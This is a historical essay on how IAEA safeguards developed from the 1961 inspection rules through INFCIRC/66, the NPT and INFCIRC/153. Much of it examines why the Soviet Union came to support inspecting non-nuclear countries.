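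For a reactor under full safeguards, the government normally sent two sets of reports a year, one on how the operator had used the reactor and one on where the nuclear material was. It had to report an unusual loss within 48 hours and give two weeks' notice before moving material in a way that changed the amount under safeguards. Inspectors could compare the plant with the design the agency had approved, audit the records, test the measuring instruments, and weigh or sample the material.

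The more plutonium or enriched uranium a reactor used or could make in a year, the more often inspectors could visit, up to six times a year. The agency's example of a reactor that merited six visits was a 100-megawatt graphite-moderated power reactor running on natural uranium. Such a reactor could make 25 to 30 kg of plutonium a year, or about 5 kg between visits, which is less than a significant quantity.

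Inspectors were also supposed to visit often enough that the "total possible error" in measuring the material used or produced between visits stayed within 200 grams. A footnote defined this error as one standard deviation. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, about a third of them are larger than one standard deviation, so the actual error could be well over 200 grams even when the rule was met.

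Safeguards ended when none of the conditions that had triggered them still applied. They could also lapse temporarily while material was away for reprocessing or testing, if the country put an equal amount of other material under safeguards or if the quantity was small.

### A week's notice

The Board began discussing how inspectors should behave while it was still working on the main rules, and it took 18 months to agree. The Inspectors' Document, which it approved in June 1961, let a government reject any inspector the agency proposed and withdraw its approval of an inspector at any time. If a government kept rejecting inspectors, the Director General could take the matter to the Board.

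For a routine inspection, the agency had to give at least a week's notice and provide the inspectors' names, their time and place of arrival and a list of what they wanted to see. The government could choose where the inspectors entered the country and which routes they took, and could send its own officials with them as long as this did not cause undue delay. The government also had the right to hear the results and dispute them before the Board. Only a special inspection after an incident could take place at shorter notice.

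Fischer recalls that many governments were taken aback, even shocked, at the idea of admitting foreign inspectors to what were then their most advanced research and industrial sites. They worried about espionage, and they resented that the nuclear powers, the Euratom countries and Eastern Europe would not have to admit inspectors. The Board also decided that inspectors must be full-time agency staff, not officials on loan from their governments, and that it would approve each appointment. It never rejected the Director General's choice, but developing countries often complained that too few inspectors came from their countries.

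The Statute had promised inspectors access "at all times", so a week's notice was a large concession. An operator would find it hard to disguise missing fuel at a research reactor in a few days, but the notice could matter a great deal in a country with several plants. A government that had taken plutonium from one store could use the week to replace it with plutonium from another, then return the borrowed plutonium before inspectors visited the second store.

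### The first inspections

The agency carried out its first safeguards inspection in Norway, in 1962 according to Fischer and in 1961 according to Wedekind. The inspectors checked the design of a "zero power" research reactor, which sustains a chain reaction but produces almost no heat and therefore almost no plutonium. The reactor was well below the three-megawatt limit for exemption, so the visit was useful as practice but provided little information about diversion.

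In 1962 the agency also agreed to apply safeguards to research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo. The United States offered its four trial reactors that year, and Britain later let inspectors practise at its Bradwell power station. Since both countries already had nuclear weapons, nobody needed to know whether they were diverting material from these reactors, so the visits only tested the agency's methods.

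### Large reactors

Like Tokai, the power reactors that the United States and Canada were planning to sell to India were too big for the 1961 rules. In February 1963 the Board agreed to extend the rules to reactors of any size, with three abstentions and no votes against. India did not object this time, perhaps because it wanted the reactors. In June the Soviet Union, which had changed its position on safeguards, voted for the detailed text. The General Conference endorsed it by 57 votes to 4, and the Board gave final approval in February 1964.

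The extension, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964), kept most of the 1961 procedures, including the triggers and the rules for ending safeguards. But the agency could now ask for up to 12 routine reports a year, and for progress reports while a reactor was under construction. The number of inspections rose with the size of the reactor. Once the formula gave more than 12 a year, which happened at 60 kg of plutonium a year, inspectors could have access at all times. At roughly one gram a day per megawatt, the 585-megawatt Tokai reactor would make that much in under four months at full power.

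Safeguards on large reactors also applied to every generation of plutonium, as the Americans had wanted in 1956. If safeguarded fuel went into an unsafeguarded large reactor, safeguards applied to a share of the plutonium produced, in proportion to the safeguarded fuel. If more than 30 per cent of the fissile isotopes in the reactor were under safeguards, they applied to all of the plutonium.

### INFCIRC/66

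Early in 1964 the Board asked another working group, again under Randers, to rewrite the whole system. It finished within a year. The Board provisionally approved the new rules on 25 February 1965, in a resolution printed in IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965), by 22 votes to none. Switzerland and South Africa abstained. That September the General Conference endorsed the rules unanimously, and the Board put them into effect as INFCIRC/66. It added procedures for reprocessing plants in 1966 and for conversion and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. (A conversion plant changes the chemical or physical form of nuclear material so that it is easier to use.)

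The complete text, IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968), is much clearer than its predecessor. Safeguards apply to nuclear material and plants in the three situations the Statute allows: an agency project, a supply agreement or a single government's request. They then extend to any material that passes through a safeguarded plant and any plutonium made from safeguarded material. That plutonium is safeguarded material too, so the rule applies again to whatever it produces, in reactors of any size.

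Exemptions became more generous. A government could now ask the agency to exempt up to 1 kg of fissile material, whereas the 1961 rules had required an annual report on anything above 200 grams. The ten-tonne limit for natural uranium and the exemption for small reactors did not change.

The agency also lost its power to reject a plant's design on the grounds that it might serve a military purpose. It could now review the design only to make sure the plant could be inspected, and could request only the minimum information it needed for this. Only the Board could ask a country to stop building or operating a plant.

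Governments still sent accounting and operating reports, between two and 12 times a year for a reactor and every month for a reprocessing, conversion or fabrication plant. They had to report unusual losses without delay. Inspectors could audit the records, measure and sample the material, examine the plant and its instruments, and check what the operators were doing, but could not run the equipment themselves or give orders to the staff. Where inspectors had access at all times, they could now arrive without the week's notice if safeguards required it, and each agreement had to spell out the arrangements for this.

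Safeguards on nuclear material ended if the country returned it to the supplier after extracting any plutonium made in it. They also ended if the agency decided that the material was used up, too diluted to matter or practically impossible to recover. A country could also free material from safeguards by substituting other material of the same element with at least the same fissile content. This made sense because the inspectors needed to account for a quantity of material, not particular atoms.

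Safeguards could also end when the agreement expired, which made less sense. The rules called it only "desirable" for agreements to provide for continued safeguards on plutonium made under them. A government that negotiated a short agreement without such a clause could wait for the agreement to expire and then legally do what it liked with the plutonium, unless the supplier had secured a separate promise.

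Reprocessing was the hardest stage to inspect, because plutonium solution flowing through pipes is much harder to measure than fuel rods are to count. The agency tested its new procedures in August and September 1967 at a plant in West Valley, New York. Ten inspectors followed ten tonnes of used fuel from the Yankee power station through the plant, in the agency's first use of resident inspectors. They looked for *material unaccounted for*, the difference between the amount expected from the records and the amount measured, and found that it was less than 0.3 per cent of the total processed. This was a good result for a first attempt, but it took one inspector for every tonne of fuel, and the same percentage would be less reassuring at a large plant. If a plant separated about 2.7 tonnes of plutonium a year, 0.3 per cent would be a significant quantity.

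Even in 1968, the rules had no procedures for enrichment plants. INFCIRC/66 included such plants in its definition of nuclear facilities, but left the Board to work out how to inspect them when the need arose. The agency could therefore inspect almost every stage of the plutonium route to a bomb, but had no agreed way to inspect a plant making highly enriched uranium.

### The effective kilogram

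The agency needed a common unit for deciding how much inspection a plant should get, because a tonne of natural uranium is much less useful to a bomb-maker than a few kilograms of plutonium. The 1961 rules already had a formula for converting partly enriched uranium into an equivalent weight of fully enriched uranium. INFCIRC/66 turned this formula into the *effective kilogram*.

One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction:

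effective kilograms = weight × enrichment²

Ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent is therefore 10 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 8.1 effective kilograms. A thousand kilograms enriched to 3 per cent is 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.9. The larger stock contains 30 kg of uranium-235 and the smaller one 9 kg, but a country would have to enrich the larger stock much further before using it in a bomb. Squaring the enrichment roughly allows for that work. For natural uranium, the weight is multiplied by a fixed factor of 0.0001, so ten tonnes is one effective kilogram.

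A reactor's score was the largest of three figures: the nuclear material it contained, the amount that went through it in a year, and the plutonium or other fissile material it could produce in a year. The agency could make no routine inspections of a reactor that scored one effective kilogram or less. It could make one a year for a score of up to five, and one more for each further five, to a maximum of 12 at 60. Above 60, it had access at all times. These were upper limits, and the agency had to make fewer visits if fewer were enough. It was also supposed to consider whether the country had a reprocessing plant.

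The rules were stricter for fabrication plants, where material was easier to remove than from a running reactor. Inspectors could visit a plant with up to five effective kilograms of material twice a year, although the agency did not normally expect to inspect one with one effective kilogram or less. They could visit a plant with more than five at any time.

| Material | Effective kilograms | Routine inspections a year if in a reactor | If in a fabrication plant | If in an ordinary store |
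|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg of uranium at 90% | 8.1 | Up to 2 | Access at all times | Up to 2 |
| 1,000 kg of uranium at 3% | 0.9 | None | Normally none | 1 |
| 8 kg of plutonium | 8 | Up to 2 | Access at all times | Up to 2 |

The reactor column includes only the material inside the reactor. If the reactor with 1,000 kg of low-enriched fuel could also make 6 kg of plutonium a year, its score would be 6 effective kilograms and inspectors could visit twice a year.

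The scale works fairly well for plutonium production, because a reactor below the 60 kg limit can make no more than 5 kg between visits if it is inspected at the maximum frequency. It works less well for existing stocks. Under these rules, eight kilograms of plutonium, which is a significant quantity, could sit in a store for six months between routine inspections. The scale also counts a kilogram of fully enriched uranium the same as a kilogram of plutonium, although the agency later decided that a first bomb needed about three times as much uranium-235 as plutonium.

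### The plant next door

Under INFCIRC/66, a government promises not to use "certain items" for any military purpose, and the agency checks those items, an arrangement known as *item-specific safeguards*. As under the Statute, inspectors have no right to enter a plant outside the agreement, even if it is next to one they inspect.

A country could have two 40-megawatt reactors like CIRUS on the same site, with only one under safeguards. Running at full power all year, each could make about 14.6 kg of plutonium, which would entitle the agency to three routine inspections a year at the safeguarded reactor. Even if the inspectors accounted for every gram there, the country could make enough plutonium for a bomb in the other reactor without breaking the agreement, provided that reactor used no safeguarded fuel and the government had not promised another country to use it peacefully.

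Moving safeguarded fuel from one reactor to another can extend safeguards to the second reactor, but not always to all the plutonium it produces. If the safeguarded fuel supplies less than 30 per cent of the fissile isotopes in the second reactor, the agency can safeguard only a matching share of the new plutonium. The government can use the rest as it wishes.

Both reactors might also send their used fuel to the same reprocessing plant. If the plant was not itself under safeguards, the government and the agency could agree to limit inspection to the fuel store until safeguarded fuel moved into the rest of the plant. If the operators could not keep safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel apart, the inspectors would follow the whole batch and then agree with the government on which part of the output stayed under safeguards. The inspectors had to leave once the last safeguarded material was gone,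 and the plant could then go back to extracting plutonium for bombs.

To close this gap, the agency needed governments to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, as most countries later did under the NPT. Better measurements could not close it, because the missing information was about plants the agency had no right to see. The older rules remained in force for countries that stayed out of the treaty. At the end of 1995, INFCIRC/66 safeguards still covered some plants in India, Israel and Pakistan, and all three countries were running other nuclear plants that inspectors could not visit.

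## Why the Soviet Union came to support safeguards

The Soviet Union opposed the agency's first inspection rules in January 1961 but voted to extend them to large reactors in June 1963. By 1967 it was insisting on agency inspectors in West Germany, where the United States might have settled for Euratom's. It had wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading since at least September 1957, the date of an explicit Soviet proposal mentioned in Quester's *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1972). The question is why Soviet officials came to accept inspection as a way to stop the spread.

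### Siding with India

In a note of 1 October 1955, the Soviet government accepted an agency that would hold nuclear material and control its use. It had joined the talks that summer hoping for political influence and scientific contacts, and it did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear technology. Soviet physicists badly needed the contacts. In July 1954 a commission under Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the Soviet bomb project, had reported that Soviet research lagged seriously in some areas of nuclear physics, partly because Soviet scientists never met foreign ones. None of these aims depended on inspection, so the government could drop its support for strong controls once opposing them became more useful.

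In Washington in the spring of 1956, Soviet delegates voted with India against several provisions of the Statute. At the New York conference that autumn, American officials thought the Soviets had become less supportive of a draft they had seemed to accept in April.

Roland Timerbaev was a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the NPT and later represented his country at the agency. In *Transcript of Interview with Roland Timerbaev* (Hooper and Rissanen, 2007), he said the Soviet Union in this period disliked the detailed procedures in Article XII but did not object very much on its own account. It mostly backed India, Egypt and other countries that were vehemently against them, which was an easy way to win friends.

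Soviet diplomats also worried about setting a precedent. In disarmament talks the United States argued that no agreement was safe without outside inspection, and the Soviet Union answered that inspection amounted to espionage. Quester points out that accepting the need for inspectors at reactors would have seemed to concede the argument about weapons. The dispute affected a series of Irish resolutions at the United Nations against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union supported the first, in 1958, while the United States abstained because the text did not mention verification.

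The Soviet Union's exports gave it another reason to oppose inspection. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, notes that the Soviet Union promised in the late 1950s to help China acquire nuclear weapons. It was sending China reactors and fuel without strict safeguards, so it could hardly demand inspectors at Japanese reactors.

Soviet officials disagreed over how far to resist safeguards. Timerbaev recalled that the nuclear ministry wanted the Board to stop drafting detailed procedures because it thought Article XII was enough. The Foreign Ministry under Andrei Gromyko disagreed, so Soviet delegates took part in the drafting, though not very actively. Timerbaev had worked for the Foreign Ministry and was speaking more than 45 years later, so his account may favor it.

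Vasily Emelyanov, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, had a more technical objection. He told the British that strict controls were necessary only at reprocessing and enrichment plants, and that a power reactor for India should not face onerous controls. This made some sense for a country without a reprocessing plant, but Emelyanov apparently did not know that India intended to build one.

### From consent to insistence

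The change took about four years.

| Date | Soviet position |
|---|---|
| February 1963 | Does not vote against extending inspection to large reactors |
| June 1963 | Votes for the detailed rules |
| February 1965 | Votes for INFCIRC/66 |
| September 1965 | Proposes a non-proliferation treaty that does not mention safeguards |
| March 1966 | Says it is willing to consider agency safeguards on non-nuclear countries under the treaty |
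| November 1966 | Proposes that these countries accept agency inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities |
| 1967 | Refuses to accept Euratom's inspections as equivalent to the agency's |

These steps may have had different causes. The cause of the first must have been present by February 1963, but the demand for compulsory inspection in 1966 could have had a later cause. Soviet documents might settle this, but Timerbaev (1999) wrote in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that many were still secret.

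### Large reactors

Soviet delegates gave way first on large reactors, as we would expect if the spread of power reactors changed Soviet minds. Japan's Tokai-1 reactor, which was too large for the 1961 rules to cover, could make enough plutonium for more than 20 bombs in a year at full power. Timerbaev also recalled that in 1963 the Pentagon listed about two dozen countries that might acquire nuclear weapons, most of them developed countries that could afford such reactors.

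India wanted foreign power reactors and had dropped its opposition to the extension, so Soviet delegates could no longer please India by fighting it. This probably helps explain why they stopped objecting in February 1963. It does not explain their later enthusiasm, since a government that had only lost its reason to object could have abstained.

### Cuba and the test ban

The Board's decision came four months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Timerbaev believed the crisis had changed Soviet policy in many areas, including safeguards. In *Roland Timerbaev*, an interview the Arms Control Association published in 2017, he said that serious negotiations on nuclear weapons began only after the crisis.

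The crisis came early enough to have caused the change, which began in February 1963. The treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water did not, since it was not signed until August. The test-ban talks suggest that the crisis had done little to change the Soviet view of inspection at home. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory to check for underground tests. The United States wanted seven, and the two sides eventually left underground tests out of the treaty.

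Better relations made it easier for Soviet delegates to vote with the Americans in Vienna, but they were probably not the main cause of Soviet support for safeguards. If they had been, the Soviet Union would likely have become more open to inspection in general, but it became more open only to the inspection of other countries.

### China

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, 20 months after the Board's decision on large reactors. The test therefore cannot explain why the Soviet Union changed its position, though it may have strengthened Soviet support for INFCIRC/66 four months later.

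The break between the Soviet Union and China fits the dates better. Soviet nuclear help to China had ended by about 1960, and the quarrel was fully public by 1963. Quester argues that after this the Soviet Union would not give nuclear weapons to any communist state, so it had less to lose from a ban. It had also seen what could happen when a supplier did not impose strict controls. He thinks Soviet aid must have sped up the Chinese bomb, and that Soviet leaders probably never intended China to have one.

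But a government that regretted helping China could have stopped exporting reactors, or kept taking back the used fuel, without involving the agency. When his interview with Hooper and Rissanen turned to China, Timerbaev put the question off. He listed détente (the easing of relations after the Cuban missile crisis), Germany and Japan as possible causes of the change, but not China. The break with China probably removed an obstacle to supporting inspection but gave the Soviet Union little reason to support it.

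### West Germany and the Multilateral Force

Timerbaev considered West Germany the most important cause. The war had ended less than 20 years earlier, and West Germany's nuclear industry was growing fast. In 1954 it had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the promise did not cover making them elsewhere. According to Timerbaev, West Germany signed a secret agreement with France in 1957 to build an enrichment plant and make nuclear weapons on French soil. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the agreement when he came to power the next year, but the Soviet government had found out.

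The Soviet Union already feared West Germany before 1963. In July 1956 and again in March 1957, it publicly warned that Euratom would allow West Germany to produce atomic weapons, yet in those same years it supported India's opposition to safeguards. Fear alone therefore did not lead it to support inspection. Something had to make the danger seem closer, and Timerbaev points to West German interest in enrichment and reprocessing plants.

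Another possible explanation is NATO's proposed Multilateral Force. The best-known version was a fleet of surface ships carrying American Polaris nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. The State Department wanted to give the Germans and others a sense of participation in nuclear defence without letting them fire the missiles on their own. American officials first raised the idea in 1960 and began to promote it seriously in early 1963, just as the Soviet position on safeguards was changing. The US government intended to keep a veto, but Quester notes that some State Department officials hinted that a European body might one day control the force without an American veto.

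The coincidence in timing is less persuasive than it looks, because safeguards could not have stopped the force. An inspector can find out whether plutonium is missing from a West German reactor, but not whether West German officers have a say in launching American missiles. If the Soviet Union had been concerned mainly about the force, it would have concentrated on banning transfers of weapons, as its draft treaty of September 1965 did. The draft forbade giving weapons to alliances and left out safeguards. Timerbaev explained the omission as a tactical choice to settle transfers first. In an oral history for the Wilson Center in 2016, he called nuclear sharing within NATO "the main issue" in the treaty talks.

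The Multilateral Force therefore seems to have delayed Soviet pressure for compulsory inspection. In March 1966 the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin told the disarmament committee in Geneva that everything else would be easy once the two sides had agreed on transfers. They agreed that autumn, as the United States was giving up the force, and on 17 November the Soviet Union proposed compulsory agency inspection.

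That year Soviet officials explicitly linked inspection to Germany. In September the head of the Soviet delegation to the agency, I. D. Morokhov, told Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that West Germany was the main Soviet concern. According to Seaborg's diary, Morokhov said that if West Germany accepted agency safeguards on its reactors, the Soviet Union would have to arrange the same for Eastern Europe. He also wanted stricter safeguards than the agency then applied. By December Seaborg had concluded that the Soviets would accept compulsory safeguards as long as the treaty did not require inspection inside the Soviet Union or treat Euratom as the agency's equal.

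This is better evidence than Timerbaev's recollections, because Seaborg recorded it at the time. It is strong evidence for the steps the Soviet Union took in 1966 and 1967, but weaker for 1963. Under the 1963 rules, the agency could send inspectors to India and Japan, but not to American-supplied reactors in West Germany, because the US agreement with Euratom left inspection there to the Europeans. Soviet officials may have been building up the agency for later use in Germany, and Timerbaev recalled that the West Germans disliked some of the Soviet proposals in the Board in 1963 and 1964. But no known Soviet statement from February 1963 confirms such a plan.

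The same objection applies even more strongly to Japan. Japan had volunteered for agency inspection in 1958, so the Soviet Union did not need to change its policy to get inspectors into Japan's American-supplied plants.

In 1967 the Soviet negotiator Timerbaev proposed a compromise in the quarrel over Euratom. It let countries negotiate with the agency "either individually or together with other States", so the Euratom members could do so as a group. The Soviet Union gave up a useful grievance in return for a better chance of inspection in West Germany. This counts against a more cynical explanation that Quester considers, that the Soviet Union used safeguards mainly to embarrass West Germany. Soviet attacks on Euratom certainly contained some propaganda, but if embarrassment had been the main aim, Soviet negotiators should have kept the quarrel going.

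### Cooperation between the delegates

American and Soviet delegates sometimes worked well together long before 1963. In *The Cold War, the developing world*, Roehrlich describes their understanding during the Statute negotiations as "at times strikingly good". But the Soviet Union opposed the agency's inspection rules for years afterwards, so good relations between delegates did not determine its policy.

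From 1961, Emelyanov dealt in Vienna with Henry Smyth, a fellow scientist and former US atomic energy commissioner. They got on well, which probably made their meetings more productive. If their relationship had caused the change in Soviet policy, that policy should have softened gradually after Smyth arrived, but Quester finds consistent opposition to agency inspection until 1963. Timerbaev remembered very active cooperation in the Board after that. By his account, the Soviet delegation became "more Catholic than the Pope" about safeguards and sometimes made proposals that the Americans supported over West German and Japanese objections.

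Personal relations mattered more when both governments already wanted an agreement but could not settle on the wording. In mid-1967 Timerbaev and his colleague Vladimir Shustov went sailing on Lake Geneva with two American negotiators, George Bunn and Culver Gleysteen. They also took a mountain railway above Montreux, where Timerbaev suggested the wording that allowed Euratom countries to negotiate together. The Arms Control Association's *Roland Timerbaev (1927–2019), At the Vanguard of Nuclear Nonproliferation* says both sides had instructions not to compromise.

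The delegations then sent the text to Washington as a plan by the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roschin, and to Moscow as a plan by his American counterpart, William Foster. They hoped each government would find it easier to accept a concession from the other side. The trick nearly failed when the American ambassador in Moscow discussed the "Roschin plan" with Gromyko, who called it the "Foster plan".

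### Inspectors for other countries

Compulsory inspection suited the Soviet Union because the treaty imposed it only on countries without nuclear weapons. Agency inspectors would enter West Germany and Japan but not the Soviet Union. Timerbaev told Hooper and Rissanen that the treaty "was aimed at Germany and Japan". The first American draft, in 1965, might also have put the nuclear powers' civilian plants under inspection. Once American officials realised that the Soviet Union would not accept this, they began to favour safeguards only in non-nuclear countries.

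Inspectors would also enter Soviet-allied countries in Eastern Europe, whose governments were wary of foreigners. But the Soviet Union took back the used fuel from the reactors it supplied and did not intend to let these countries build reprocessing plants, so inspectors were unlikely to find worrying amounts of plutonium.

The political drawbacks were greater. Quester describes the Soviet Union pressing Arab governments to sign the treaty in July 1968, although Israel did not sign. The Soviets also irritated India and Japan by urging them to join, and apparently warned Romania to stop criticizing the treaty publicly. He takes this as evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to stop proliferation generally, not only to gain a political advantage over West Germany. That seems right for 1968, but it does not show what they wanted five years earlier.

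The Soviet position on cost also depended on who was paying. In 1956 Soviet delegates wanted to cap the agency's budget, to which the Soviet Union would have to contribute. In the late 1960s Soviet spokesmen disputed other countries' complaints that inspection would be too expensive or troublesome for them.

The Soviet Union kept refusing inspection at home. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the agency, and Britain made a similar offer, partly to answer the complaint that only non-nuclear countries would bear the burden of inspection. The Soviet Union dismissed such offers as gestures, with some justification, since both countries already had bombs. Quester nevertheless thinks a Soviet offer would have helped persuade reluctant governments, and he attributes the refusal to an aversion to inspection left over from the 1950s.

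That refusal lasted until the 1980s. The Soviet Union signed a safeguards agreement covering plants on its own territory on 21 February 1985, and it came into force on 10 June, according to the IAEA's published text. By then the agency had little money to inspect a country that already had the bomb. It had once been interested in a Soviet fast breeder reactor (a type designed to make more fissile material than it uses), but Timerbaev recalled that it decided it did not know how to safeguard one and did not want to pay to find out. In 2007 only about ten plants were under safeguards across all five nuclear powers combined. Russia was by then asking the agency to inspect a new enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, but its safeguards staff were not very interested.

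## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1971 model agreement

By 1968 the agency had rules for inspecting almost every kind of nuclear plant, but governments could still choose which plants those rules covered. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took most of that choice away from countries without nuclear weapons.

### A treaty with a blank article

Ireland had been asking the UN General Assembly since October 1958 for a treaty against the "wider dissemination of nuclear weapons". In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for one. The resolution left later negotiators to decide how to check that countries kept their promises.

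The American draft treaty of 1965 called for "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards". Fischer explains that "equivalent" referred to Euratom's safeguards. The Soviet Union objected that accepting Euratom's safeguards would let a small group of NATO countries inspect themselves. At the agency's General Conference in 1966, Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to put all their nuclear activities under agency safeguards if West Germany did the same. Norway proposed that every country without nuclear weapons make the same commitment.

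On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to the disarmament committee in Geneva. They left Article III, on safeguards, blank because they still disagreed about Euratom. By then they had agreed on who could have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union had wanted to settle first. Their next draft, on 18 January 1968, filled in Article III. Every non-nuclear-weapon state would accept the agency's safeguards, and the Euratom countries could negotiate their agreement as a group.

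### What Article III requires

Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), requires each non-nuclear-weapon state that joins to accept safeguards under an agreement with the agency. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

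Safeguards apply to all source and special fissionable material in all the country's peaceful nuclear activities, whether on its territory or anywhere else under its control. They apply whether the material is in a large plant or a university laboratory, and whether the country imported it or mined it. Among the treaty's non-nuclear members, this ended the inequality Bhabha had complained of in 1956 between countries with uranium mines and countries without.

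The treaty's ban is in one respect narrower than the Statute's, which rules out "any military purpose". The treaty forbids only nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may fuel a submarine with enriched uranium, though it may not make even a "peaceful" nuclear explosive.

The treaty also set deadlines for agreements with the agency. Countries that had joined by the time it came into force, on 5 March 1970, had 180 days to start negotiating, and countries joining after those 180 days had to start by the day they joined. Each agreement had to be in force within 18 months of the start of negotiations, so the original members had until about the beginning of March 1972. The treaty specified no penalty for being late.

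No member may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process, use or produce fissile material, unless the material is under "the safeguards required by this Article". The rule also covers sales to countries outside the treaty. Fischer describes it as applying only to the supplied material and whatever came from the sale, though the phrase could also mean that the buyer must put all its nuclear material under safeguards. On Fischer's reading, a country that stayed out of the treaty could buy a reactor, accept inspectors there and keep them out of its other plants, while a country that joined had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

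The rule still gave the United States some influence over its allies. According to Fischer, the United States could no longer legally supply fuel for reactors in Belgium, Italy and West Germany until those countries joined the treaty and accepted agency safeguards on all their nuclear material.

### The countries that were exempt

West Germany, Italy, Japan and Canada expected to face the most inspection because they had the largest nuclear industries among countries without nuclear weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected in 1967 that only countries without such weapons would have to accept safeguards.

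Part of their objection was commercial, because their companies competed with American, British and French ones. Inspectors would take up a German operator's time and might see its industrial secrets, problems its American competitor would not have. Governments also feared that the treaty would cut them off from enrichment and reprocessing, the technologies they needed to make their own fuel. The other part was about status, since the treaty made a lasting distinction between countries that had tested a bomb by the end of 1966 and everyone else.

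The usual reason given for not inspecting countries that already have bombs is that safeguards would have nothing useful to detect there. That does not address a German company's worry about an American competitor that is exempt from inspection.

The United States and Britain had offered to open their civilian plants to inspection to help with that problem, starting when safeguards took effect in the non-nuclear countries. The agency could not afford to inspect all of the American civilian industry, or even all of the British one, so it needed a way to choose. Maurice Timbs, the Australian member of the Board of Governors, proposed that it pick plants with the most advanced technology or particular importance for international trade, and change its selection from time to time so that no company bore the burden of inspection for long while a competitor did not. West Germany and the other leading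 industrial countries supported these criteria.

Timbs's criteria are sensible if the aim is to share a commercial burden, but they would make little sense for finding diverted plutonium. The burden never became equal. The US agreement with the agency was signed in November 1977 and came into force in December 1980, 13 years after President Johnson's offer. Governments had expected the agency to select a significant share of the plants offered, but Fischer reports that it never had the money to inspect more than a few in each country. The nuclear powers could also leave out any plant they considered important to national security.

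In return for giving up nuclear weapons, the non-nuclear countries got a right to peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV and a promise of "negotiations in good faith" on disarmament in Article VI. The agency checks only whether the non-nuclear countries keep their side of this bargain.

### The Safeguards Committee

The agency had started preparing before the treaty came into force. Between 1967 and 1969 it asked many experts how to safeguard a large national nuclear industry as a whole. Much of the thinking came from the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe in West Germany, under Wolf Haefele and Karl Wirtz. In 1969 the agency set up a second safeguards division, for research and development. Its staff drafted a complete agreement and tried it out with Finland, which was eager to be the first country to conclude one.

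The staff based their draft on INFCIRC/66. The Director General sent it to governments in March 1970, and their 31 replies showed that revising the old rules would not be enough. On 6 April, after some argument, the Board set up a committee open to every member of the agency, and 48 countries took part. It first met on 12 June under Kurt Waldheim of Austria, who soon left for a post at the United Nations and was replaced by Bruno Straub, a Hungarian scientist. Some NATO countries doubted that such a sensitive job should go to someone from a communist country, but Fischer says that Straub did it outstandingly well.

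In the committee, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted strict safeguards and wide access for inspectors, as did Canada and most of Eastern Europe. The leading industrial non-nuclear countries wanted the rules to specify in more detail what inspectors would do. They had a strong position, because the treaty would be worth little without West Germany and Japan, and neither intended to ratify it until it knew exactly what inspection would involve.

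The committee finished on 10 March 1971, less than nine months after its first meeting. The 1961 rules had taken about 20 months from first drafts to final approval, although they covered only small reactors. The Board quickly approved the committee's work. Only France dissented, over how to share the costs, and it later withdrew its reservation. The agency would pay for safeguards from its regular budget and limit the share that poorer members had to contribute.

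The text is known as INFCIRC/153, and the agency reprinted it with corrections as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its 116 paragraphs describe what each country's agreement should contain. By the end of June 1971 the agency was negotiating 29 agreements on this basis, and Finland concluded the first on 9 February 1972.

### What West Germany, Japan and others gained

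The most important concession was that on routine inspections, inspectors may go only to *strategic points*, which are locations the agency and the government have agreed on in advance, and to the plant's records. A strategic point might be the place where operators weigh finished fuel or take samples from a tank. Euratom's members pressed for this restriction, and the idea was already in the treaty's preamble. INFCIRC/153 defines the points as the places that together give the agency the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards, so on paper inspectors can see everything they need to account for the material.

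Euratom's members also succeeded in limiting safeguards to nuclear material, whereas INFCIRC/66 had covered plants and equipment too. Because heavy water is not nuclear material, for example, the new limit excluded it, although India could not have run CIRUS without it.

The agency has to use instruments where it can, so that it needs fewer people in the plants. This helped companies worried about spies, and Fischer also gives a technical justification for it. Once safeguards cover a country's whole nuclear industry, inspectors can follow material from plant to plant. If a fabrication plant reports sending 500 kg of uranium to a reactor, the reactor should report receiving 500 kg. An operator who wants to hide a theft from a shipment then needs help from someone at the other plant.

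The agency also relies on the government's own accounts. Japan wanted it to check only that the government was carrying out its controls, without checking the results. The United States, the Soviet Union and others refused. Under the compromise, the agency would verify the "findings" of the national system, partly through its own "independent measurements and observations". The agency should inspect less if a country has a good system.

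This saves work, but it is a poor reason to trust a government. A national accounting office can catch a careless operator or a thief. If the government itself decides to divert plutonium, however, the office can't be relied on to expose it, because the accountants work for the government. A competent office may even make the diversion harder to notice. The system therefore depends on the agency's right to take its own measurements.

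Several provisions protect commercial secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must keep it confidential. If a government considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors have to study the drawings in that country and leave them there. As before, a government can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials along on visits.

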